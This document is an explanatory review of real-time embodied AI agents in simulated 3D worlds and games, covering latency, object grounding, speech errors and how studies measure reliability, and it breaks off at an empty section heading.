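# Real-time embodied agents in simulated 3D worlds: how they fail and how their reliability is measured

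## What is an agent that sees, hears and talks in a 3D world?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body. The body can be a robot's or a simulated one, such as a character in a video game or an animated face on a screen. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) also includes wearable devices such as smart glasses. It excludes AI agents that exist only on the web, because they have no body, and remote-controlled drones, because they have too little autonomy to be agents.

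When a person in a simulated kitchen says "bring me the red cup", the agent there must hear the request, find the cup, fetch it and reply. These tasks cover most of what such an agent has to do. The kitchen is a simulated 3D environment, which is a computer-generated space with objects and rules, such as a game or a research playroom.

Agents often hear and reply through a cascaded pipeline, in which separate models for speech recognition, language and speech synthesis run one after another. Each step adds to the latency, the delay between an event, such as the end of a person's sentence, and the agent's response. A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people do, so a person who has asked for an object can add "the one on the shelf" while the agent is still saying "sure". People also give backchannels, short signals such as a nod or "mm-hm" that show attention without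 taking the turn. An agent that mistakes an "mm-hm" for a new instruction may stop before it reaches the shelf.

Finding the cup requires grounding, which means linking words to the particular objects, places, people or events they refer to. The agent can search for the cup in images of the kitchen, or it can read the engine state, the simulator's own record of positions, objects and events. The choice affects which mistakes the agent can make. An agent that reads "red cup, top shelf" in the record will not confuse the cup with a red bowl because of a blurry image, but it can still fetch the wrong cup if there are two red ones in the room. The agent then has to walk to the cup, grab it, carry it and notice when the job is done. An episode is one recorded run of the whole task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

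### Characters on a screen and agents in a shared world

Embodied agents without a physical body fall into two families. The first consists of on-screen characters that face the user and converse. The user is in the real world, usually in front of a camera and a microphone, and the character uses its body to support the conversation by looking, nodding, gesturing and smiling. *Agents through the ages* (Withanage Don, André and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these characters, describes KRISTINA, a multilingual companion that reminds older people to take their medication, and TARDIS, in which adolescents rehearse job interviews with a virtual interviewer.

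Shared-world agents act in the same virtual space as the user. Their bodies carry things, open doors and fight, and many have little or no facial expression. Fung and colleagues group them with on-screen characters as "virtual embodied agents", since an avatar in a virtual world may well do both jobs eventually. It is better to separate the two when studying failures, because they can fail in different ways. An on-screen character can nod at the wrong moment but doesn't handle objects, whereas a game teammate can bring the wrong item even if it never has to interpret a gesture.

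Some systems don't fit neatly into either group. *CoPlay* (2026), for example, is about companions that watch frames from games such as Stardew Valley and must decide when to speak and what to say.

### Rea, the Playroom and the agents that followed

Work on embodied agents that hold conversations goes back to the 1990s. *Embodiment in Conversational Interfaces* (Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues, 1999), from the MIT Media Lab, presented Rea, a life-sized virtual estate agent on a projection screen. Two cameras tracked the user's head and hands, a microphone picked up speech, and Rea answered with a synthetic voice, gestures and facial expressions while pictures of houses appeared behind her. The paper defined embodied conversational agents as those that, like people talking face to face, recognise and produce both verbal and non-verbal signals, take turns, give feedback, repair misunderstandings,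 and distinguish contributions that manage the conversation from those that add content.

Rea followed explicit rules for managing the conversation. If the user began to speak while Rea was talking, Rea gave up the turn at once. If the user only began to gesture, Rea treated this as a wish to speak and stopped at the nearest sentence boundary. Rea treated a pause of less than 500 milliseconds in the user's speech as a request for feedback, and might nod or say "mmhmm". This feedback had to come quickly, so a reaction module handled it in under 500 milliseconds while slower modules worked out what to say. Cassell and colleagues noted that a user can hear a late "yes" as indecision.

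Rea's understanding of content was much more limited. The speech recogniser accepted only phrases from a fixed grammar, and the replies came from a program that mirrored features of the user's last utterance. In the paper's sample conversation, the user answers a question while Rea is still talking, and Rea has to ask him to repeat himself. The paper contained no user test of Rea. Its evidence came from Gandalf, an earlier character that discussed the solar system. Users preferred Gandalf to a character that showed only emotions, but they spoke less fluently with Gandalf, and it handled repairs badly.

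Rea had no world to act in. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group introduced one, the Playroom, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The Playroom is a set of randomly arranged 3D rooms with toys, furniture and household objects. Two players entered each room, a setter and a solver. The setter received a prompt, looked around and made up a task, which the solver tried to carry out. One prompt told the setter to ask the solver to bring one or more objects and to refer to them by colour, which is nearly the same as the red cup request.

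In the Playroom, human setters typed instructions into a chat box. The agents that later took over the players' roles also read and wrote text, using a vocabulary of about 550 words, and could not hear. They saw a stream of small images, 96 by 72 pixels, in which a box outlined any object within reach of the hand. They chose 15 actions a second to move, look around and grab objects. The agents learned mainly by imitating people, from 610,608 episodes of human pairs that averaged 55 seconds and lasted at most two minutes. Setters typed 320,144 different utterances in those episodes, a variety that would have been hard to script.

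In the third stage, a large pretrained model controls the body. Withanage Don and colleagues write that rule-based characters are predictable but break down quickly outside the situations their designers foresaw, while learned ones are flexible but hard to constrain, and hard to diagnose when they fail. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a learned agent that Google DeepMind's SIMA Team built on the company's Gemini model. It plays commercial 3D games through the same interface as a person, receiving video frames and sending keyboard and mouse actions, and it can also converse. When asked in the space game No Man's Sky to find out what some egg-shaped objects were made of, it walked over, read the label on the screen and reported that they were plants containing carbon. When asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it chose the red one.

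These examples show conversation and action together, but the success rates in *SIMA 2* come from tasks with written instructions. SIMA 2 inherits Gemini's ability to process audio, but when the team went beyond text, it mostly tried images, such as a rough sketch of a tree for the agent to find. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well SIMA 2 would handle a spoken request in a noisy room.

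PUBG Ally has roughly the opposite abilities. It hears the player, talks back and acts, but it does not look at the game. Ally is an AI teammate from the game company KRAFTON for the shooter PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS, and it was in public beta in June 2026. In an interview published by NVIDIA, whose software Ally uses, two of its developers explained that speech recognition transcribes what the player says while the agent fetches the state of the match as plain text. They gave an example of text that begins "You are armed with M416, 24/30 bullets in the magazine."

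Other agents see and hear but have no 3D world to move or act in. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take in live sound and video and answer in speech, including Google's Gemini Live and OpenAI's Realtime models. It used 237 recorded clips from video calls between two people, so the person on the other side could not react to what the agent said. The paper also covers systems that add an animated face to a speech model, but these receive only sound.

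The closest match to the whole kitchen scene may be the research platform in *EMIP* (Terao, Sagara and colleagues, 2026), which connects people and AI agents to one Minecraft world where they can all act at the same time and talk over each other. Its misleadingly named "Vision" component delivers structured data from the game, not images, and leaves out whatever is too far away or hidden behind blocks.

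| System | Receives | Produces | World it acts in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rea | Speech; camera tracking of head and hands | Speech, gestures, facial expressions | None | Cassell and colleagues |
| Playroom agents | Small images; typed text | Movement, grabbing, text | Research playroom | *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* |
| SIMA 2 | Video frames; text instructions in the measured tests | Keyboard and mouse actions, text | Commercial games and research worlds | *SIMA 2* |
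| PUBG Ally | Speech; engine state as text | Speech, game actions | One map and one mode of PUBG | NVIDIA |
| Vision-speech agents in VideoFDB | Sound and video of a person | Speech | None | Mazumdar and colleagues |
| Agents on EMIP | Speech; filtered engine state | Speech, game actions | Minecraft | Terao and colleagues |

No agent in the table combines images of a 3D world, live speech, conversation and action. Each agent's results therefore depend on the senses it had. If PUBG Ally picks up the wrong rifle, the cause is not a visual error, and if a Playroom agent lifts the wrong toy, the cause is not misheard speech. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that comparing any two game-playing agents requires first asking what the game supplied and what was left to the AI.

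### Why researchers use simulation

The Playroom team said they used a virtual room to study perception, control and language together without the trouble of robot hardware. Simulation is also safer, because an agent can drop thousands of cups while it learns without breaking real ones or putting anyone near a moving robot arm.

A simulator can also restart exactly the same situation, which is impossible in a real kitchen. The SIMA Team starts its tests from saved game states, and in Minecraft it ran 50 tasks with 15 random seeds each. A seed is a number that determines the layout of the world. EMIP lets researchers configure a scene, record a session and replay it. It also stores what each agent observed at each moment of game time, so if an agent fails to fetch a cup, a researcher can check whether the cup was ever among its observations. If it was, the agent failed at a later step, either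 in choosing the object or in carrying out the action.

A simulator can also give programs access to the true state of its world. A program can check "lift the cube" against the cube's position, without a human watching. The Playroom researchers also used this state in training. They trained the agents' visual system partly on lists of which coloured objects were in view, but withheld those lists once the agents were acting on their own. Commercial games seldom give outsiders this data. For those games, the SIMA Team wrote programs that read messages on the screen or inspect pixel colours and the agent's key presses, and it used human raters where no such check would work. KRAFTON could give Ally the engine state because it owns the game.

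Simulation leaves out much of the real world. An agent can pick up an object with a single grab command, without controlling fingers or dealing with weight or a slippery handle. The SIMA Team writes that the complexity of simulators is limited by how much physical realism, and how many other agents, researchers can put into them. Simulation also limits how people communicate with the agent. Typed instructions don't convey tone of voice or hesitation, and a player whose hands are on the keyboard can't easily point at a shelf.

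EMIP can run the Minecraft clock faster than normal, but Terao and colleagues point out that this does not speed up the language model, the audio processing or the human participants. Tests with live people therefore remain slow and costly, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from agents working alone on written tasks.

### What reliability means

The usual measure of an agent is its success rate, the share of episodes judged successful. This rate depends on who or what judges the episodes. In interactive evaluation, a person interacts with the agent live and judges it. A scripted probe is a test task whose instruction and success check are written as code. DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (STS) replays recorded situations, lets the agent continue from there and has people rate the result. A model judge is an AI model that scores behaviour against written criteria. Mazumdar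 and colleagues used one to score the conversations in VideoFDB.

Even an apparent success can be debatable. In one Playroom episode between two people, the setter was looking at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift "the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard beside the same table. The researchers counted the episode as a success because the keyboard fitted the words, but a person who wanted the aeroplane might disagree. People who rate recordings sometimes disagree too, so the SIMA Team collects five ratings for each video.

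A success rate is also too coarse to measure reliability. A reliable agent's behaviour is correct, timely and repeatable, and one percentage can hide a failure in any of these. KRAFTON's developers similarly say that players want a teammate to be "useful, timely, and reliable during a real match". An agent that brings the right cup after a minute of silence passes most scripted checks, although the person has probably fetched the cup by then. However, even experienced human players can fail under strict time limits. Some SIMA tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and players often ran out of time, partly because of inattention and equipment delays. The team therefore reports human scores both with and without the limit.

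Repeatability needs its own measure, called consistency, which is how often an agent succeeds when the same situation is repeated. For example, two agents could each fetch the cup in 80% of episodes, spread evenly over ten kitchens. Agent A has an 80% chance in every kitchen, while agent B always succeeds in eight kitchens and always fails in the other two. If a user picks a kitchen at random and asks for the cup five times, agent A has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding every time, assuming the attempts are independent, and agent B has an 80% chance. The user can also learn which kitchens to avoid with agent B, but can't predict when agent A will fail.

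The difficulty of a test also depends on whether the agent has trained in that world. The saved game states in the SIMA tests do not appear in the training data, but the maps, menus and items are familiar to the agent. A harder test uses a held-out environment, which is a world that was not used in training. For SIMA 2, one of these was ASKA, a Viking survival game with its own menus and rules.

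## How does the agent answer and act fast enough?

An agent can be slow to work out which cup "the red one" means because the cup stays on its shelf, but an opponent in a shooter keeps running while the agent decides what to do. Suppose a game draws 30 frames a second and an agent takes 1.5 seconds to turn what it sees into a key press. In that time the game draws 45 frames, and a target running straight at 5 metres a second moves 7.5 metres. If the agent aims at the old position, it will miss, even though it recognised the right target and understood the order.

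A smaller model responds faster but is usually less capable. Many designs therefore use a fast component to keep the body moving and a slower language model to interpret requests, plan and talk. PUBG Ally is split this way, whereas SIMA 2 uses one model for almost everything.

### PUBG Ally: speech, text and hand-written reflexes

When a player shouts "grab the Beryl upstairs", meaning a rifle, speech recognition on the player's own computer turns the shout into text. This is hard because players use slang, abbreviations and the names of places on the map, in English, Korean or Chinese. If the recogniser writes "barrel" instead of "Beryl", every later step starts from the wrong word, because the language model receives only the transcript, not the audio.

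The transcript triggers a language model with 2 billion parameters, which is very small for a current model. An event in the match can also trigger it, so Ally sometimes speaks first. The model chooses which observation tools to call, and they return text from the engine state about Ally, its teammate, nearby items or the fighting. Each reading is accurate at the moment of the call, but it can go out of date and covers only what the model requested. If the model checks its ammunition and not the nearby items, it may promise a rifle that is no longer there. KRAFTON's developers told NVIDIA that they trained the model to call the tools again instead of relying on earlier readings.

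Next the model produces words, which a speech synthesis model reads aloud, and an order for the game, which a behaviour tree carries out. The two can disagree, so Ally may answer "got it" and then stay where it is. KRAFTON's automated tests include a check that speech and actions are consistent.

A behaviour tree is a branching set of hand-written rules that the game reruns at every update, many times a second. Ally's tree moves the character, aims and reacts to gunfire without calling the language model. The tree also introduces errors. A correct order to fetch the rifle may still fail because no rule covers a blocked staircase, or because the rule for returning fire takes over just as Ally reaches the top. The developers spent a significant share of their engineering effort deciding which situations the tree should handle and which the language model should handle.

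KRAFTON also tried language models in the cloud, but the network and model delays together often made the answers too slow for squad talk. Running everything locally removed the network delay. To save more time, KRAFTON keeps part of the model's prompt the same from turn to turn, so the computer can reuse earlier calculations and process only what has changed. The interview doesn't include the time between a player's shout and Ally's reply, or the speed or error rate of any stage.

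### SIMA 2: one model that writes key presses

For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team retrained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models, to see, reason, talk and act. The agent has no behaviour tree and gets no engine state.

At intervals, the model receives the latest frame of the game at 720p, which has about 130 times as many pixels as the images the Playroom agents saw. The first possible error is misreading this frame, which no tool call can correct. The software adds the frame to a history that also holds the user's instructions and the model's earlier reasoning and replies. If a relevant instruction or event is no longer in the history, the model has to act without it.

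The model then writes text, which can include private reasoning, a reply to the user, a set of actions, or some combination of these. Because the actions follow the reasoning in the same stream, a mistaken inference such as "that glow is the campfire" can send the agent the wrong way and lead it to repeat the mistake in its reply.

An ordinary program uses fixed rules to convert the action text into commands for 96 keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. The commands may still be imprecise or late, and the scene keeps changing while the game plays each chunk of actions. According to *SIMA 2*, precise control through keyboard and mouse remains an open problem, as does robust visual understanding of complex 3D scenes. For example, if a deer bolts while the agent is hunting it in the Viking game Valheim, the agent has to make split-second decisions without any hand-written code to make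 them for it.

Most of the training data came from people playing games. Their recordings contained key presses but no commentary, so the team had the larger Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. The team also included some of Gemini's original training data to preserve the model's general abilities.

A bigger model without this training would not have been enough. On the automatic tests, unmodified Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and unmodified Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after considerable work on their prompts. Acting through a keyboard is a separate skill that Gemini had not learned from text and images.

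### Who steers while the model thinks

The SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite for its low latency, although it knew that Gemini Pro reasons better. It then tried to get both speed and better reasoning by combining the two models. Every so many steps, Gemini Pro looks at the recent video and writes an instruction for SIMA 2 to carry out. Pro also writes a summary for its own next call, which serves as the system's long-term memory. The combined system built a campfire from a diagram, gathering wood and stone, opening the build menu and reporting progress along the way. The paper's demonstrations show that this design can work, but not how often it does. The written handover can also cause errors. An instruction may no longer fit the situation when SIMA 2 receives it, and anything Pro leaves out of the summary is lost once it is no longer in the video Pro can see.

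*ZETA* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives much more detail about timing. Its agent plays Grand Theft Auto V from screen images through a gamepad. It takes written tasks and reads text on the screen, but doesn't use speech. A fast model called the Policy controls the character, and a slower one called the Brain keeps track of the mission.

Five times a second, the Policy receives a new image and writes commands for a window that opens 200 milliseconds later and lasts 200 milliseconds. The previous command runs in the meantime. In training, the researchers paired each image with what human players did during that later window, so the Policy learned to steer for where things were about to be. The runner from the opening example covers 1 metre before the new command starts and 2 metres before it ends, a much shorter distance to anticipate than 7.5 metres. If a command arrives late, the system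 cuts off its end, or discards the whole command if the window has closed.

With each command, the Policy also indicates whether to keep its plan, revise it, or have the Brain reconsider the objective. After a small revision, the Brain updates its notes while the Policy keeps issuing commands. The software pauses the game for a full review, so ZETA plays in real time only between these reviews. Pausing is possible in a single-player game, but not in an online match or a live conversation.

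A fast controller trained on human play can learn to just repeat its last command, because people often hold the same button for a long time and repetition matches the recordings very well. Lu and colleagues gave repeated actions less weight in training. Their model completed 20 of 47 test tasks with this correction, while an otherwise identical version without it completed 2. They also reviewed failures from an earlier version and found errors caused by the fast layer rather than by a misunderstood goal. In one chase on foot, the character kept adjusting its position and camera near a wrecked bus while the target ran deeper into the depot.

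*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the slow model write its own fast layer. AutoPILOT is a harness, the software around a model that determines what the model sees and how its output becomes action. It lets general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol control browser games through screenshots. One call to GPT-6.1 Sol takes a median of 6.1 seconds, during which the same runner would cover about 30 metres.

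In each call, the model can send a single action, send a list of actions that the software plays back without reading the screen, or write a short Python program called a controller. The controller reads the screen and reacts to it for up to two minutes without calling the model again. Each step takes about 0.4 seconds, so a controller can act about 15 times in the time one model call takes.

In the shooter Praxis Fighter X, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a controller that found the ship by its blue pixels and nearby bullets by their bright magenta, then moved away from the bullets while firing. After three losses, this program won the game 86 seconds into the episode. This worked only because the colours stayed the same. If the model describes the screen incorrectly, such a program will rapidly repeat the mistake.

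To limit the damage, six kinds of event return control to the model, including a request from the program, a screen that requires a choice, and a sudden change of scene. But if the program loses a life and the game restarts, the program keeps playing, and the model learns of the loss only at the next of these events.

| Agent | Perceives | Fast layer | Slow layer | When the slow layer steps in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
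| PUBG Ally | Speech; engine state as text | Hand-written behaviour tree | 2-billion-parameter language model | When the player speaks or an event occurs |
| SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro | Video frames; text and images from the user | SIMA 2, trained mainly on human play | Gemini Pro | After a set number of steps |
| ZETA | Screen images and on-screen text; written task | Policy, trained on human play | Brain | At the Policy's request or at intervals; a full review pauses the game |
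| AutoPILOT | Screenshots; written task | Programs written during the game | GPT-6.1 Sol or another general model | When a program ends, asks for help or meets certain changes on screen |

Failures are easier to explain when the fast layer is written as code than when it is learned. KRAFTON's programmers can read the rule that made Ally run into a wall, and a researcher can likewise read AutoPILOT's Python. A learned controller such as ZETA's Policy handles scenes that nobody wrote a rule for, but when it takes a wrong turn, no line of code explains why.

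### What happens when the game does not wait

Zhao and colleagues measured how much slow thinking hurts an agent's performance by running the same games with and without a moving clock. Their benchmark, AFK-Bench, contains 120 browser games in three groups of 40. In "hostile" games, a player who does nothing soon loses a life or the whole attempt. "Benign" games keep moving but do not punish inaction, and turn-based games change only when the player acts. The researchers sorted the games with a script that stopped all input for 60 seconds and checked what happened.

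The game froze during every model call in the paused version and kept running in the real-time version. An episode ended when the agent succeeded, when the game reached its own end, or when the agent had used 100 model calls, 2,000 seconds of game time or 2,000 actions. A lost game restarted within the same limits. GPT-6.1 Sol played each game three times, which makes 360 real-time episodes for each harness.

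The table compares the success rates of AutoPILOT and VISTA when both use GPT-6.1 Sol. VISTA is a harness that has a detailed visual memory but sends at most one action per model call.

| Games | VISTA, paused | VISTA, real time | AutoPILOT, paused | AutoPILOT, real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 56.7% | 16.7% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
| Benign | 55.8% | 37.5% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Turn-based | 55.8% | 60.8% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
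| All | 56.1% | 38.3% | 73.1% | 68.6% |

The turn-based games act as a control because the clock should make no difference there, and neither harness does worse in real time. In hostile games, VISTA scores 40 percentage points lower in real time and AutoPILOT about 11 points lower. Since the model is the same in both cases, VISTA's low real-time score is weak evidence about whether GPT-6.1 Sol understands the games. VISTA's visual memory did not help, since it gives the model a better view of a frame that is already out of date. OpenAI's plain Codex harness, which lacks visual memory, reached 38.9% in real time.

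Latency explains only part of AutoPILOT's lead. AutoPILOT is also 17 points ahead when the clock is paused, because one of its calls can launch hundreds of actions, while VISTA needs a call for each one. Running out of calls ended 208 of VISTA's 222 failed real-time episodes. In a smaller test with one episode per game, tripling the call limit raised VISTA's score from 37.5% to 55.0%, while AutoPILOT scored 69.2% with the original limit. In the hostile games, VISTA never scored above 37.5%, whatever the limits.

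Removing AutoPILOT's controllers but keeping its lists of actions lowered its success rate in hostile games from 62.5% to 50.8%. Removing the lists as well lowered it to 22.5%. Programs that could not read the screen while they ran won almost as many games as those that could, 78 against 83. Much of the benefit in these games seems to come from acting often, whether or not the program can read the current screen.

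For a teammate in a live match, the most important result may be the effect of restarts. On the first attempt at a hostile game, AutoPILOT won 11.7% of the time and VISTA 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT reached 54.2% and VISTA 15.8%. AutoPILOT becomes fast by losing, rewriting its program and trying again, so a player who needs covering fire immediately would get only its first-attempt performance.

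With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a higher reasoning setting made each of AutoPILOT's calls longer but raised its success in real time from 53.3% to 69.2%, while VISTA rose from 30.0% to 36.7%. A slow call is worthwhile if it produces a good program that then runs for a minute or two. Speech has no such program to make up for the delay, because the person is waiting for the answer itself.

Lu and colleagues found that time pressure had a similar effect in a commercial 3D game. They gave GPT-6.2 Sol, a large general model, direct control of the gamepad on 47 tasks from Grand Theft Auto V. It succeeded at 36.2% of them while the game kept running and at 74.5% when the game paused for its reasoning. ZETA succeeded at 66.0% on a single attempt, with pauses only for full reviews by the Brain. GPT-6.2 Sol therefore exceeded ZETA's single-attempt rate only when the game paused for its reasoning.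 The comparison between the two systems does not isolate speed, because they also had different tools. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol planned one second of input at a time and had no Brain.

These experiments show how delay affects an agent's actions, but none of them included a conversation. A person listening for a reply may judge the same delay differently.

### How people react to a slow reply

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual agents that answered after one of three delays.

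The 54 participants in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* did not know that speed was being varied. Of these, 31 preferred the agent that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 liked the one that took 6.5 seconds least. If delay had made no difference, each of the three speeds would have received about 18 votes on each question. The delays also affected participants' trust in the agent and their willingness to keep using it.

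The same total delay can come from a reply that starts late or one that arrives slowly. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikolina Roso and colleagues in which 34 participants held simulated role-playing conversations with game characters. The researchers varied the wait before the first token separately from the time for each later one. Slow delivery had a stronger negative effect than the initial wait. Ratings also differed between characters, so delay was not the only influence.

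Two agents could each take 3.5 seconds to give a 30-token reply, one by waiting 0.5 seconds and then needing 0.1 seconds per token, the other by waiting 2.9 seconds and then needing 0.02 seconds per token. Roso's result suggests that people may well prefer the second, although the two would score the same on a test that records only total time. But the result comes from conversation alone. In a firefight, a long silence before "behind you" could make the warning useless, even if the words then arrived smoothly.

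Shortening a character's replies is an easy way to reduce delay in a cascaded pipeline. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) studied a virtual reality game in which players interrogate a suspect. Speech synthesis took longer when the language model's reply was longer, and the model's own latency tended to rise as the game went on. The delays also fluctuated, which can frustrate players who have got used to a certain rhythm.

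Few developers seem to enforce response budgets. Of the 42 papers covered by *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), three set budgets such as limits on tokens or actions. Another three generated their material before the game began, which removes the wait but prevents the character from answering anything unexpected. One of the slowest games, built on GPT-4, took 15 seconds to respond, and 40% of participants named latency as a problem.

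### What speed costs

The agents use very different amounts of hardware to respond fast enough. KRAFTON compressed Ally's model to fit beside PUBG on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while ZETA's Policy uses eight H200 data-centre processors for a single game. Speed also depends on how efficiently a model is run, as well as on its size. When Lu and colleagues ran their model without optimised execution, its average response time rose from 169 to 879 milliseconds, too slow for five decisions a second.

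A smaller model also reasons less well, and training it to act can weaken its reasoning further. After its gameplay training, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower in relative terms than the original Flash-Lite on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. Players may not notice them when giving a simple instruction, such as to cut down a tree, but they matter more when an instruction takes several steps of inference to understand.

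Memory is the other large source of delay, because a model takes longer to respond when it has more history to process. SIMA 2 therefore uses a limited context window, the amount of text and images it can consider at once. The SIMA Team lists the resulting short memory among the agent's limitations.

ZETA's Policy keeps at most 16 rounds of images and commands, or 3.2 seconds of play, and regularly discards the older half. Everything earlier survives only as written notes. Even with this short history, the system had to process the remaining rounds again after each cut, and those responses took about 220 milliseconds, too long for a 200-millisecond schedule. Lu and colleagues solved this by alternating between two copies of the Policy, so that one prepares the history while the other acts. This reduced those response times to about 135 milliseconds but required twice as many processors.

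Ally keeps short written records instead. Within a match, it stores the player's recent speech and recent events. Between matches, it stores earlier results and facts such as the player's name, preferred weapons and favourite landing places. After one player asked it to look out for a Beryl rifle, Ally began finding one in the following matches without being asked. These notes are quick to read, but they only help with what somebody decided to record.

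KRAFTON also saved effort by limiting Ally to a single map, Sanhok, and a single mode. A fixed list defines which items Ally can use, which it can recognise but not use, and which do not exist for it. A larger model used this list to produce example responses, and KRAFTON trained the small model to imitate them. Ally can also look up details of weapons and rules in a prepared dictionary. This approach lets a 2-billion-parameter model talk competently about Sanhok, but a new map would need new landmarks, new examples and more training.

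## Why does it pick the wrong object or misread an instruction?

An agent that reacts in time can still act on the wrong thing. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes an agent working from images and a typed instruction in the Playhouse, a 3D environment similar to the Playroom. Told to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow", the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched it to a nearby cushion.

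| Part of the instruction | Words | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "touch" | Touched one object with another |
| Target | "the candle" | Touched a cushion |
| Spatial relation | "right of yellow candle" | Found the yellow candle but did not look to its right |
| Instrument | "with pillow" | Held the yellow candle |

The agent chose the right action and recognised the yellow candle, but it missed the relation "right of", which should have led it to the neighbouring candle. It also held the yellow candle, which was only a landmark, instead of the pillow. An agent that picked out "touch", "yellow candle" and "pillow" but ignored the grammar connecting them would make much the same mistakes. In another run from the same starting situation, an agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle, so the images and controls were good enough for the task.

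### How F.A.C.U.L. splits a command

Some agents separate these parts explicitly. *F.A.C.U.L.* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-directed companion for Tencent's shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite. Speech recognition turns the player's order into text. BERT-FID, a small language model, then splits the text into commands and labels who should act, what they should do and which objects they need. If the player says "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot", the companion receives an order to move to the red door and leaves the loot to the player.

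BERT-FID also outputs a confidence score. In training, the researchers penalised it for confident answers to commands outside its categories, because a confident misreading makes the companion do the wrong thing. When its confidence is low, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters takes over and writes a short Python program from predefined functions such as "move" and "open door". A behaviour tree carries out the result, as in PUBG Ally.

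To find the red door, the system compares the player's description with text labels in the game's own list of objects and, if too few match, with images of the objects. It then ranks the candidates by how well they match, how far away they are and whether they lie in the right direction. In one example, the object that best matches the words scores 0.9 for similarity but only 0.1 for distance, because it is far away. The system instead picks an object that scores 0.8 for similarity, 0.8 for distance and 0.6 for direction.

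Longer descriptions require several searches. When F.A.C.U.L. is asked to find a cardboard box behind the red sofa on the first floor of the motel, it locates the floor, then the sofa, then a box near the sofa. With the candle instruction, this method would find the yellow candle and then search to its right.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 2,550 commands from 100 game sessions. Players marked each response with a thumbs up or down, and at least two experienced players corrected the failures. BERT-FID alone interpreted 74.9% of the commands correctly. The larger model interpreted 90.8% correctly, up from 64.2% before it was trained on the game's commands. Together, the two models interpreted 88.6% correctly, with the larger model handling only 402 commands.

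The complete system, including object matching, took about 613 milliseconds to respond and was right 87.2% of the time. At that rate, two or three commands would go wrong in a 20-command session. The tests began with transcripts, so they do not separate mishearing from misreading.

In a separate study, 24 regular players compared F.A.C.U.L. with random human teammates, a command wheel and playing alone. They particularly favoured F.A.C.U.L. for carrying out commands accurately. But the researchers chose players who had already used it, which may have raised its ratings.

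### Misheard words

Most direct measurements of mishearing in simulated homes are a few years old. For *Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents* (2023), Chang, Zhu and colleagues turned written household instructions into synthetic speech and replaced some of the words with noise. If noise covers the last word of "put the egg in the microwave", a recogniser that uses only sound may output "fridge". A recogniser that also receives the agent's camera view has a better chance of recovering the right word, because the microwave is in view.

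When all common nouns were masked, adding the camera view raised the share of missing words recovered from 48.0% to 56.8% in familiar rooms and from 48.4% to 52.0% in new ones. An agent trained on written instructions completed more tasks with the camera-assisted transcripts, but fewer than with the original text.

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used spoken instructions in a simulated home, where a person begins a chore such as setting the table and asks an assistant to fetch some of the items. Five people recorded 280 instructions. The researchers then added background noise and generated versions with foreign accents or mispronounced words, bringing the total to 3,080 recordings. A cascaded pipeline with OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser identified the right goal in 64% of trials, compared with 80% for human listeners.

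The share of words misheard was a poor predictor of whether the assistant identified the right goal. Google's Gemini got 27% of the words wrong and Whisper 39%, yet from sound alone both led to the right goal equally often. An assistant can miss several filler words without harm, but a single error that turns "tomato" into "potato" ruins the request.

SIFToM, the researchers' own system, acts on the transcript if it leads to a plausible goal. If not, it also considers what the person has been doing. Suppose the sound favours "potato" over "tomato" by 0.6 to 0.4, but the person is making a salad, which favours "tomato" by 0.9 to 0.1. Multiplying the two scores for each word gives 0.06 for "potato" and 0.36 for "tomato", so the assistant fetches a tomato.

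SIFToM raised accuracy to 74%. About 70% of its wrong guesses still helped with the chore, compared with fewer than 40% for the other models. But SIFToM needs a complete list of possible goals in advance, and it could override an unusual request that the person meant, such as putting a potato in the salad.

More recent measurements come from agents without a body, and they differ on how much mishearing affects performance. In *RealWebAssist* (2025), which tested web assistants, background noise raised the share of misheard words from 1.4% to 28.1% but lowered task success by only 1.9%. The web page probably helped the assistants work out what the user meant. *SpeechGym* (2026) compared voice agents on the same tasks in speech and in text. Mishearing almost never occurred in text, and the wrong actions and endless loops that follow from it were much rarer.

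People can often correct such errors themselves. In *HandProxy* (2025), participants used speech to control a virtual hand in an immersive 3D scene, and the system carried out 717 of their 781 commands correctly. One further attempt fixed 85.5% of the errors, usually after the participant had rephrased the command. Trying again is enough when the hand has failed to press a button, but it can't undo an action such as a companion throwing a grenade into the wrong room.

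### Unrecognised objects and wrong relations

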